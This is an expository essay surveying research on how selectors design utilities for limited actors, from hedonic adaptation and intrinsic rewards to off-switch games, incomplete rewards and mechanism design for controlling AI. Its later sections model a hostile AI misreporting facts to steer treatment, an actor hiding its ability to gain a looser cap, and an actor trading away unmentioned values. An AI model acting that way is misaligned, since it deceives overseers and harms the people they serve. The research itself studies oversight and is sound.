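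When both effects are present, the benchmark is the actor's own last harvest plus the change in the neighbours' average. Suppose everyone has been gathering 100, and then the neighbours rise permanently to 120 while one individual stays at 100. The benchmark for that individual is 100 + 20 = 120, so the individual is unhappy. In the next period the neighbours' average doesn't change, so the benchmark returns to 100 and the individual is happy again. In this model, envy therefore fades as people get used to their neighbours' success.

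Success doesn't bring lasting happiness, because a good harvest raises the next benchmark. An actor who foresaw this might hold back now to keep the next benchmark easier to reach. Rayo and Becker answer that people may be unaware of the effect, and cite psychologists who found that people underestimate how far they will adapt.

### The utility that guides a choice and the utility felt later

*The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) argues that nature has a reason to keep the actor unaware. It begins with a finding by the psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman: people expect they would be much happier in California, mainly because of the weather, but Californians are no happier than anyone else. Psychologists distinguish "decision utility", which guides the choice to move, from "experienced utility", which people feel after moving.

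In Robson and Samuelson's model, the actor makes two choices in turn, luck affects the result of each, and nature's payoff depends on the total. The actor has the same two limits as in Rayo and Becker's model, so nature again uses benchmarks. Before the first choice, the benchmark is the best total the actor can expect. After the first result, nature resets it to that result plus the best the actor can expect from the second choice.

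For example, suppose the best choice yields 10 on average in each of two periods, and the first result doesn't affect the second. The benchmark starts at 20. The actor imagines getting 14 in the first period and 9 in the second, a total of 23, and expects to be happy. But after it gets the 14, the benchmark rises to 24 (14 plus the average of 10 for the second period), so a total of 23 leaves it unhappy.

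If the actor foresaw the reset, it would lose its reason to choose well in the first period. After the reset, an actor who makes the best second choice is happy whenever its second-period luck is good, which is half the time, whatever it chose first. Nature therefore does better if the actor makes its first choice as though the benchmark would stay at 20. On average, people who expect to be delighted will then be less happy than they expected, and people who expect to be miserable will be happier.

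Schkade and Kahneman concluded that people may be making a mistake when they move to California. Robson and Robalino disagree, arguing that decision utility leads to the best choice about moving and experienced utility leads to the best choices after the move. That is true if "best" means best for nature, which uses happiness only to steer behaviour. Someone who moves to be happier still has a good reason to ask Californians how they feel.

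### A scale that adjusts itself

Rayo and Becker work out where the benchmark should be but don't explain how a brain could put it there. *Adaptive Cardinal Utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2022) proposes a mechanism. In its model, an actor uses a scale with a limited number of marks to choose between two options whose outcomes chance has already fixed. If a mark lies between the two outcomes, the actor can tell which is better. Otherwise the outcomes seem equal, and the actor picks at random.

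The actor makes the fewest mistakes when an outcome is equally likely to fall into each gap between marks. For outcomes spread evenly from 0 to 100, nine marks should be at 10, 20 and so on up to 90, and the actor then chooses wrongly 5 per cent of the time. If the range later narrows to between 40 and 60, only the mark at 50 is still useful, and the error rate rises to 25 per cent. Moving the marks to 42, 44 and so on up to 58 brings it back to 5 per cent.

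A simple rule can move the marks. Whenever an outcome falls between two marks, each moves one small step towards the other, but the ends of the scale stay fixed. Marks therefore gather where outcomes are common. Robson and colleagues prove that, if the steps are small enough, the marks end up very close to the best positions for any fixed distribution of outcomes. The actor needs no beliefs about probabilities and only has to register which two marks each outcome fell between. If nature's objective depends on the size of mistakes as well as their number, the marks should be somewhat more spread out, and a slightly more complicated rule comes close to the best arrangement.

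Robson and Robalino simulated an actor with nine marks and permanently improved its outcomes after 20,000 periods. With their numbers, average utility rises from 0.5 to about 0.87, then returns to 0.5 as the marks adjust to the better outcomes. Psychologists call this pattern the hedonic treadmill.

If outcomes keep improving, the marks never quite catch up, so average utility stays higher than it would with steady outcomes. Robson and Robalino suggest that this partly explains why pay rises with length of service. The usual explanation is that firms raise pay to keep workers after investing in their training. That doesn't fit intercity bus drivers well, since their pay also rises although they seem to have little room to improve.

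### Machines with goals their designers don't share

Computer scientists reached a similar conclusion by experiment. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, simulated animals that learned by trial and error on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. An animal's fitness was the number of steps it spent not hungry. Drinking did not directly add to fitness, but a thirsty animal couldn't eat.

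Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and many did better than any function based on fitness alone. The best one gave the animal −0.05 for each step it was hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 for each step it was hungry but not thirsty. In effect, this animal disliked thirst for its own sake. The strength of the dislike mattered, because some reward functions made animals so keen to avoid thirst that they didn't eat often enough.

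In a second experiment, the animals had to open boxes to find food, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of each animal's life. The best of more than 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes rewarding in itself. Animals with this reward practised while the boxes were empty, so they already knew how to open them when food appeared.

A lack of knowledge explains these results at least as well as limited ability does. The animals began life without knowing that thirst would stop them eating or that boxes would contain food, and the reward made up for what they hadn't yet learned.

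The simulated bird that Sorg and colleagues studied is a better test of ability, because it could always see the worm and it learned how its moves worked. When it could plan fewer than eight steps ahead, it gained from an extra reward for actions it hadn't taken recently, because it searched the grid systematically instead of wandering. At some planning depths, a bird with the best reward did at least as well as a bird that planned two steps further with the designer's reward. A bird that couldn't plan at all gained nothing, since it moved at random whatever its reward was.

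In three further experiments, the bird could plan far ahead but had a poor model of its world. In the first, it couldn't see a worm until it reached the worm's square. In the second, it couldn't tell two squares in a dark room apart. In the third, a fan blew it away from the worm, but in its model the worm's position had no effect on its movements.

| The bird's limitation | Worms per 1,000 steps with the designer's reward | With the best reward found | Benchmark |
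|---|---|---|---|
| Can't see distant worms | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Can't tell two dark squares apart | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Misunderstands the wind | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The benchmark in the first row is a bird that remembers where it has already looked. In the other two rows, the benchmark is the best a bird can do while avoiding the troublesome squares. In the first experiment, the bird with the designer's reward did far worse than a bird moving at random, which ate 6 worms per 1,000 steps. In the other two experiments, the best reward penalised the bird for visiting places where its predictions often failed, so it took a longer route to avoid them.

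The best reward can also depend on how long the actor has to learn. Sorg simulated an agent that could eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them as bait to catch fish, worth 1 each. Fishing was harder to learn. Although the designer's preferences stayed the same, the best reward led agents with up to 25,000 steps to live on worms and agents with 26,000 or more to fish.

Potential shaping never changes which policies are best, but it can't always provide the reward a limited agent needs. Sorg found that the best shaping reward was sometimes worse than a reward that changed the goal, because a limited agent may do better by aiming at something it can achieve.

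These early experiments relied on searching through huge numbers of reward functions. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a method that gradually improves the reward while the agent acts. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) continued this work. It describes all reinforcement learning agents as limited in practice by their computing power, data or representation of the world, and still calls finding the best reward a big challenge.

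### Learners who share a goal

Giving many learners the same goal can also produce worse group results than giving each its own. In *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert (2003) considers learning programs whose designer cares only about how well the whole group performs. The traditional approach rewards every program for the group's performance, so that each has U = V. Wolpert reports that in many experiments, the group performed up to orders of magnitude better when each program had a private reward designed for it.

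The common goal works poorly because a learner can't easily detect its own effect on it. Suppose each of 100 learners chooses at random between two actions, one that adds 2 to the group's total and one that adds nothing. The choices of the other 99 make the total vary with a standard deviation of about 10, so a learner would need to try each action about 200 times before the average difference between them was twice its standard error.

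The designer can subtract from the total everything the learner doesn't affect. The "Wonderful Life" utility, named after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, rewards a learner with the group's performance minus what that performance would be if the learner "had never existed", as *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* puts it. In the example, the learner receives either 2 or nothing, so it can find the better action by trying each one once.

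For any given choices by the others, this reward is V plus a constant, so a perfect maximiser that knew those choices would act the same with either reward. The private reward helps only because these learners have to discover what works. Like the common goal, it can leave the group stuck at an outcome that no learner can improve alone, even if several could improve it together.

Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, improved the method with an "Aristocrat" utility, which compares a learner's action with the average of the actions it might have taken. Private rewards can also reduce the need for communication. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) observes that when routers share a common goal, a designer has to tell each of them the whole network's traffic at each step. According to *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria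 and Price of Anarchy* (2026), researchers now widely use the Wonderful Life utility to train groups of learning agents.

### Whether limited ability is a kind of missing information

One could reply that all these actors do lack information. An actor who can't feel the difference between 50 and 52 doesn't know which is better, and a bird that can't plan eight steps ahead doesn't know which way to go. If so, these results are further examples of utility functions that make up for what the actor doesn't know.

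The reply is right about some of the cases. The animals in the box experiment lacked facts about food, and Wolpert's learners don't know what the others have contributed. Even the actor with nine marks on its scale is mathematically the same as one who learns only which gap between marks an outcome falls into. Samuelson and Swinkels's actors, who see every signal but misread some of them, could be classed either way.

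But a selector can in principle supply missing information by passing it on, and that wouldn't help the bird. The bird can already see the worm and has learned how its moves work. It lacks only the ability to work out what follows. If "information" includes everything that follows from the evidence, then a selector and an actor who look at the same chessboard don't share information unless they are equally good at chess. The proof that U should equal V still depends on the actor's ability, but this broad definition of "information" makes that requirement harder to see.

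The two explanations also make different predictions.

| Change | If U replaces missing facts | If U makes up for limited ability |
|---|---|---|
| The actor learns everything the selector knows | V becomes the best U | A different U can still be better |
| The actor gets better at planning or noticing differences | It still needs the special U | The advantage of a special U eventually disappears |
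| The selector doubles every utility | No effect | The actor notices more differences, if its scale has room |
| The range of options changes, but their values don't | No reason for U to change | The steep part of U should move |

The last row is the easiest to test on people. Experimenters could offer choices between sums of money, so that everyone knew what each option was worth, and then change the range of sums on offer. If utility adapts, people should at first make more mistakes when choosing between similar sums in the new range, then fewer as they get used to it. People can compare two numbers without consulting their feelings, so the experimenters would have to present the sums in a form that is hard to add up quickly. Robson and Samuelson cite a 1999 study by Tremblay and Schultz as evidence that the brain represents how good an option is relative to others. This fits adaptation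 but doesn't show that adaptation reduces mistakes.

Both explanations can be true of the same actor. Robson and Robalino use missing knowledge to explain why animals have utility functions at all, and noisy perception to explain why those functions adapt. Rayo and Becker's result also depends on information as well as ability, because their sharp step is best only when nature and the actor know the same things about how actions affect the harvest. If the actor sometimes knew in advance that the benchmark was too easy or too hard to reach, a step would give it little reason to try, and nature would do better with a gentler slope on both sides of the benchmark.

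## What happens when selector and actor are unsure of each other's aims

In the models so far, the selector knows what it wants, and it either installs U or knows how far the actor's aims differ from its own. People who direct artificial agents often know none of this. They can't write down everything they care about, so the agent has to guess at the rest, and training can leave the agent with aims that nobody chose.

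### An actor that does not know V

Suppose an actor wants to maximize V but isn't sure what V is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that has one possible action. The robot can take the action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth u to the person, and the robot being off is worth 0. The person knows u, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

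A robot that doesn't wait can get E[u] by acting or 0 by switching itself off, so the better of the two is worth max(E[u], 0). If it waits, a rational person allows the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative, which is worth E[max(u, 0)]. The gain from deferring is therefore

E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0).

This is never negative, because the person could always do what the robot would have done alone.

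For example, suppose u is 6 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an average payoff of 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2. If the robot waits, the person stops the action when u is −10, so the average payoff is 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. Waiting gains 3 on average because the person prevents a loss of 10 with probability 0.3. A robot that already knew u would gain nothing by waiting, since it would act when u was 6 and switch itself off when u was −10.

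Waiting helps only if the person's decision depends on u. If lightning switched off a waiting robot 30 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth only 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, less than the 1.2 from acting at once. If a person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever u is, waiting is worth 4.2 − 7.2e. This exceeds 1.2 if the person errs less than about 42 per cent of the time. If the robot were 95 per cent sure that u was 6, it would defer only to a person who erred less than 8 per cent of the time. A robot that is certain of u has no reason to defer to anyone who ever errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

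They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring is

σ² × R − |μ| × C,

where R is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with u, and C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is less certain and when the person's decisions track u closely.

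A robot that knows nothing about what people want can't tell which action to propose, so designers should not make it as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

The arithmetic is the same whether the robot is unsure of u because it doesn't know the person's tastes or because it knows V perfectly but lacks some fact that the person has. The off-switch game is therefore another case in which the actor lacks the selector's information. Nature could deal with that problem only by building a taste into U in advance, but a person who is present when the choice arises can supply the missing information by making the decision.

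Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, let the person report preferences between options instead of only a yes or no. The robot learns a utility function from these preferences before choosing whether to defer. The paper reaches the same conclusions. The robot always defers to a rational person, but it defers to a fallible one only if it tracks its uncertainty about that person's utility function instead of relying on a single best estimate of V.

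A person may have no preference between two options because they can't compare them. If the robot's designers force the person to choose, they may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. To the robot this looks like error, which weakens its reason to defer, although the person has made no mistake. The remedy is to let people say that they can't rank the options. This means giving up the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and with it the assumption that V is a single utility function.

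### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but still let the two share the same payoff. In their main example, a person wants an assistant program to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

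| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person allows the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant never asks, it runs legacy code for an average of 1 and gains nothing from modern code, so the average payoff is 0.5. The best plan is to run legacy code without asking and to ask about modern code, which the person allows only on version 2.0. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, close to the 2 they would get if both knew everything.

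An actor that wants exactly what its perfectly rational selector wants may still do best by sometimes not asking. Garber and colleagues prove that this can't happen when one party's information includes the other's. The actor can always defer if the selector knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the selector knows. This holds even when neither knows the full state, because the less informed party has nothing to add.

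Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues show this with three equally likely versions of the operating system and two types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to ask every time and for the person to allow the code only on version 2.0. The average payoff is then 1. If the person can see the whole number, the two can run the code in every case except the one with a payoff of −5. The assistant runs code A without asking and asks about code B, which the person refuses only on version 1.0. The average payoff rises to 4/3, and the assistant asks half as often. In other examples, the assistant defers less when it has less information itself.

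If both parties play as well as they can, neither more information nor a chance to talk ever lowers the payoff. If one party can report everything it has seen, the other can make every decision. If they can send only a limited set of messages, the effect on deference is unpredictable. Garber and colleagues construct games in which making one more message available turns an assistant that always asks into one that almost never does. A person who doesn't consider why the assistant is asking can also get a lower payoff after learning more.

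An assistant that skips the question in these games is serving V. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be a problem because the payoffs in the model may not include everything the person cares about, so the plan that maximises them may not be best. Their results are therefore worrying mainly for selectors whose stated V is incomplete. The researchers also assume that asking carries no penalty and that there is only one decision, and they leave open how often cases like their examples arise in practice.

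### A selector that cannot list everything it wants

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a selector who leaves something out of U. The world has L attributes, and V rises with each of them. Each attribute has a minimum, and limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. The selector can make U depend on only some of the attributes, and the actor then changes the world little by little to make U as high as possible.

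They illustrate this with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and V is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so U includes only those two.

Suppose the service starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero. V is then 16. As the actor shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, V rises to its maximum of 20 when all four attributes equal 5. But U keeps rising beyond that point, so the actor continues until diversity and well-being are both zero and the other two are about 7.1. This leaves V at about 14.1, lower than at the start.

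Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever this process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum, because until then the actor can keep trading it away for something that counts in U. How much harm this does depends on V and on how low the minimum is. Suppose there are two attributes, x and y, which can add up to at most 10, and the selector mentions only x. If V = x + y, the actor does no harm by trading y for x. Now suppose V = −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so that each attribute matters less the more of it there is. The best outcome, with x and y both at 5, gives a V of about −0.01. V drops to about −1 if y can fall to 0, and to about −148 if y can fall to −5.

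Their general theorem gives a condition for unlimited loss. For every level of V, the set of feasible states at least that good must be closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds and some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, any incomplete U eventually leads to an outcome as bad as one cares to name. If the condition fails, some incomplete U lets the actor keep returning to states above a fixed level of V. For example, V = x + y fails the condition because x can rise forever while y falls and V stays the same.

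One remedy is to forbid the actor from changing anything that U doesn't mention. Every gain in U is then a gain in V, but the actor may be unable to achieve much. In the content example it could achieve nothing, because revenue and engagement are already at their best levels when diversity and well-being are fixed at 7.

A selector that can also revise U does better. It can first include only revenue and diversity in U, with the other two attributes held fixed, and the actor will move both to 5. It can then include only engagement and well-being, which also move to 5, and V reaches its maximum of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works whenever V and the resource limit have suitable shapes and the selector always pairs the attribute that currently matters most, relative to the resources it uses, with the one that matters least. The selector never has to write down a complete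 U, but it must know which attributes matter most at each stage. The actor must also be able to keep the omitted attributes fixed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to be hard when those attributes are numerous and unknown.

A selector that is unsure how to express V therefore benefits from being able to change U. In the duopoly, by contrast, an owner gained only from incentives it couldn't secretly revise.

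### What contract law already knows about gaps

Economists and lawyers have long studied people who can't put everything they want in writing. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give several reasons why real contracts are incomplete and match them to reasons why designers misstate rewards.

| Why contracts have gaps | The equivalent for a machine's reward |
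|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every circumstance | Side effects that the designer didn't foresee |
| Drafting takes time and thought | Designing a fuller reward takes engineering effort |
| A court couldn't observe or verify some facts | No known method can teach the machine the right reward |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward |

Some of these gaps are deliberate, because two parties who expect to learn more later may do better to leave a question open than to settle it badly now. Similarly, a designer can release a system with a provisional reward and then improve it, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy, though the errors may harm people in the meantime.

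A contract for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't mention hurricanes or rotten peas, but both parties understand that a hurricane might excuse the seller and that rotten peas don't count. Courts and customs supply the missing terms. A machine that maximises its written reward has no such background, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on machines that could fill gaps as people do. The comparison between contracts and rewards is weaker where contracts have gaps for strategic reasons, such as when one party wants to keep a secret, because a designer doesn't bargain with a machine over its reward.

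### Stating preferences and showing them

A selector who can't describe V may still be able to show it by making choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested which method works better with 267 adults in the United States. Each participant first chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent to make similar choices. They then made their own choices in 13 new pairs, which showed what a perfect agent would have done. Bonuses depended on one decision, which could be the participant's own or one of the agents', so people had a reason to write useful instructions.

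Ellis and Huang then used Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, to predict the second set of choices from different kinds of information.

| What the agent received | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's choices in two easy pairs | 68% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that the model wrote after seeing the participant's first 13 choices | 73% |
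| All of the participant's first 13 choices | 74% |

Agents given a participant's choices predicted 74 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 71 per cent for agents given instructions. That difference is less than half a question out of 13, but an agent that knew nothing about the participant already predicted 65 per cent, so instructions added 6 percentage points and choices added 9. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if the pairs were hard or designed to reveal unusual attitudes to risk. A standard economic model with one measure of risk aversion, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75 per cent.

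The instructions that the model wrote from the choices did almost as well as the choices themselves, so the information can be put into words, but the participants had difficulty doing so. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while the model's averaged 1,546 and used words such as "expected" and "value" much more often.

Both methods worked less well for people whose choices broke the rules of expected utility. For example, someone might prefer a certain prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but also prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. The second choice is the first with each chance of winning divided by four, so nobody who maximises expected utility would switch. Participants could show up to four such reversals, and each one lowered the accuracy of the agent with instructions by 4.1 points and that of the agent with choices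 by 2.6 points. No standard utility function represents these people's preferences, so they had something more complicated to explain.

Participants also didn't know which method suited them. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of them and instructions for 28 per cent, with the rest tied. When Ellis and Huang asked them to pick one of the two agents, 56 per cent of those without a tie picked the more accurate one, which is not statistically distinguishable from guessing. The main results were similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But when a participant's instructions and choices conflicted and the agent had both, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 per cent. A selector who supplies both kinds of evidence therefore still depends on how the actor weighs them.

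Preferences are relatively easy to learn from choices between lotteries over money, because each option consists of a few amounts and probabilities. Choices reveal a preference only about things that differ between the options. Ellis and Huang mention a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight and gets one with an extremely long layover. If none of the traveller's past options had a long layover, neither the instruction nor the past choices would show how much the traveller minds one.

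### An actor that may be an enemy

The selector may also be unsure what the actor wants. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider an AI system whose aims are either identical to the selector's or exactly opposed to them. The selector decides which patients to treat. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The selector knows what share of patients need treatment but not which ones. The selector can give the system another fact about each patient, and the system reports how that fact relates to the need for treatment. The selector then treats every group in which, according to the report, at least half the patients need treatment.

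The report has to agree with what the selector already knows, but this is a weak safeguard. Suppose 40 per cent of patients need treatment, and the additional fact divides patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. A friendly system reports this, and the selector treats that group and earns 0.4. A hostile system could instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. This fits the known total, because two-thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent. The selector would then treat the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and earn −0.6.

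The selector can control how many patients a fact affects, but not how the system uses the fact. If 25 per cent of patients need treatment and the fact singles out 1 per cent of all patients, the system can get the selector to treat at most that 1 per cent. It can't recommend treating the other 99 per cent, because a claim that half of them need treatment would contradict the known total. The best outcome is therefore 0.01 and the worst is −0.01.

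When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, each increase in the share of patients the system can influence raises the best payoff and lowers the worst by the same amount. Suppose the selector puts a weight of α on the worst payoff and 1 − α on the best. It should then let the system influence as many patients as could need treatment if α is below 1/2, and none if α is above 1/2.

When between one-third and two-thirds need treatment, a hostile system has a choice of which group to recommend, and a middle course can be best. These are the options that matter when 40 per cent need treatment:

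| Share of patients the fact singles out | Worst payoff | Best payoff | Best choice if α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |
| Just under 20% | −0.2 | 0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| 40% | −0.6 | 0.4 | below 1/3 |

At just under 20 per cent, the remaining group is too large for the system to claim that half of it needs treatment. Above that, the system can make the claim, and the worst case suddenly involves the larger group.

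One can read α as the probability that the system is hostile, but the model is more pessimistic than that, because its worst case also assumes that the fact relates to patients' needs in the most damaging way possible. The best case assumes a friendly system and the most helpful such relation. The model leaves out actors that are only slightly biased, which are the usual subject of delegation theory.

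### An actor of unknown bias and unknown ability

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, consider milder conflicts, with the same losses as in the earlier budget example, where only the actor knows the state and the best cap for a known bias b is 1 − b. Here the selector doesn't know the actor's bias or its ability, meaning the highest action the actor can take. It knows only how the two are related. Before setting a cap, the selector can ask the actor to demonstrate its ability. The actor can demonstrate less ability than it has, but not more.

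Because of this one-sidedness, the cap must stay the same or rise as demonstrated ability rises. If the selector gave less able actors a looser cap, a more able actor would hide some of its ability in order to qualify for it.

Suppose there are two equally likely types of actor. One can take actions up to 1 and the other only up to 0.8. One has no bias and the other has a bias of 0.4. If the more capable actor is the unbiased one, the selector would like to cap its actions at 1 and the other's at 0.6. The selector can use these caps because the more capable actor has no reason to hide its ability, and the biased one can't pretend to be more capable than it is.

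If the abler actor is the biased one, the selector would like to give it a cap of 0.6 and leave the other free to go up to 0.8. But the abler actor would then claim to be less able. The best the selector can do is to set the same cap for both, at 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, which is 1 − √0.08, or about 0.72. The selector's expected losses are:

| | If the selector knows the actor's type | If it sets caps after a report | If it sets one cap for everyone |
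|---|---|---|---|
| Abler actor is unbiased | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.044 |
| Abler actor is biased | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.044 |

Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of abilities. If bias falls as ability rises, the selector does as well as if it knew the actor's ability and bias. If bias rises with ability, the selector does no better by asking for a report than by setting a single cap. If bias first rises and then falls, the selector should set one cap for actors of intermediate ability and relax it for the most able. Bergemann and colleagues call the benchmark in the first column the "complete-information payoff", but the selector still doesn't know the state, so its information isn't complete in the wider sense. If it also knew the state, it could set each cap at the right action and would lose less under the same rule of caps.

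The value of a report therefore depends on whether more capable AI systems tend to have better or worse aims. This is an empirical question outside the theory, and the selector has to know the answer before choosing a rule.

If ability is the same for everyone and only the bias is unknown, reports are again useless, since no actor will admit to a bias that would bring a tighter cap. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, if the biases aren't too large, a single cap at 1 minus the root of the average squared bias does at least as well as any menu of permitted actions. Uncertainty about the bias tightens this cap. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the selector sets the cap at about 0.72 and has an expected loss of 0.044, compared with a cap of 0.8 and a loss of 0.029 for a known bias of 0.2.

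But when the average bias is large, the selector can prefer more uncertainty. An actor with a known bias of 0.4 causes an expected loss of 0.075, while an actor equally likely to have a bias of 0.3 or 0.5 causes an expected loss of 0.073. The cap already restrains the more biased actor, so its extra bias does limited harm, and the less biased actor makes better use of its remaining freedom.

A cap limits the damage from the actor's aims without changing them. If the selector knew the bias and could change the actor's rewards, it could remove the problem by subtracting 2b from the actor's utility for each unit of action. The actor would then maximise −(a − θ − b)² − 2ba, which is highest at a = θ, the selector's preferred action, in every state. Bergemann and colleagues consider a monitor that can see the actor's bias but not the state, and may have a bias of its own. They construct a set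 of reward schedules from which any such monitor will choose one that leads the actor to do exactly what the selector wants. The selector still needs to be able to change the actor's rewards, but it doesn't need to know the state, the actor's bias or the monitor's.
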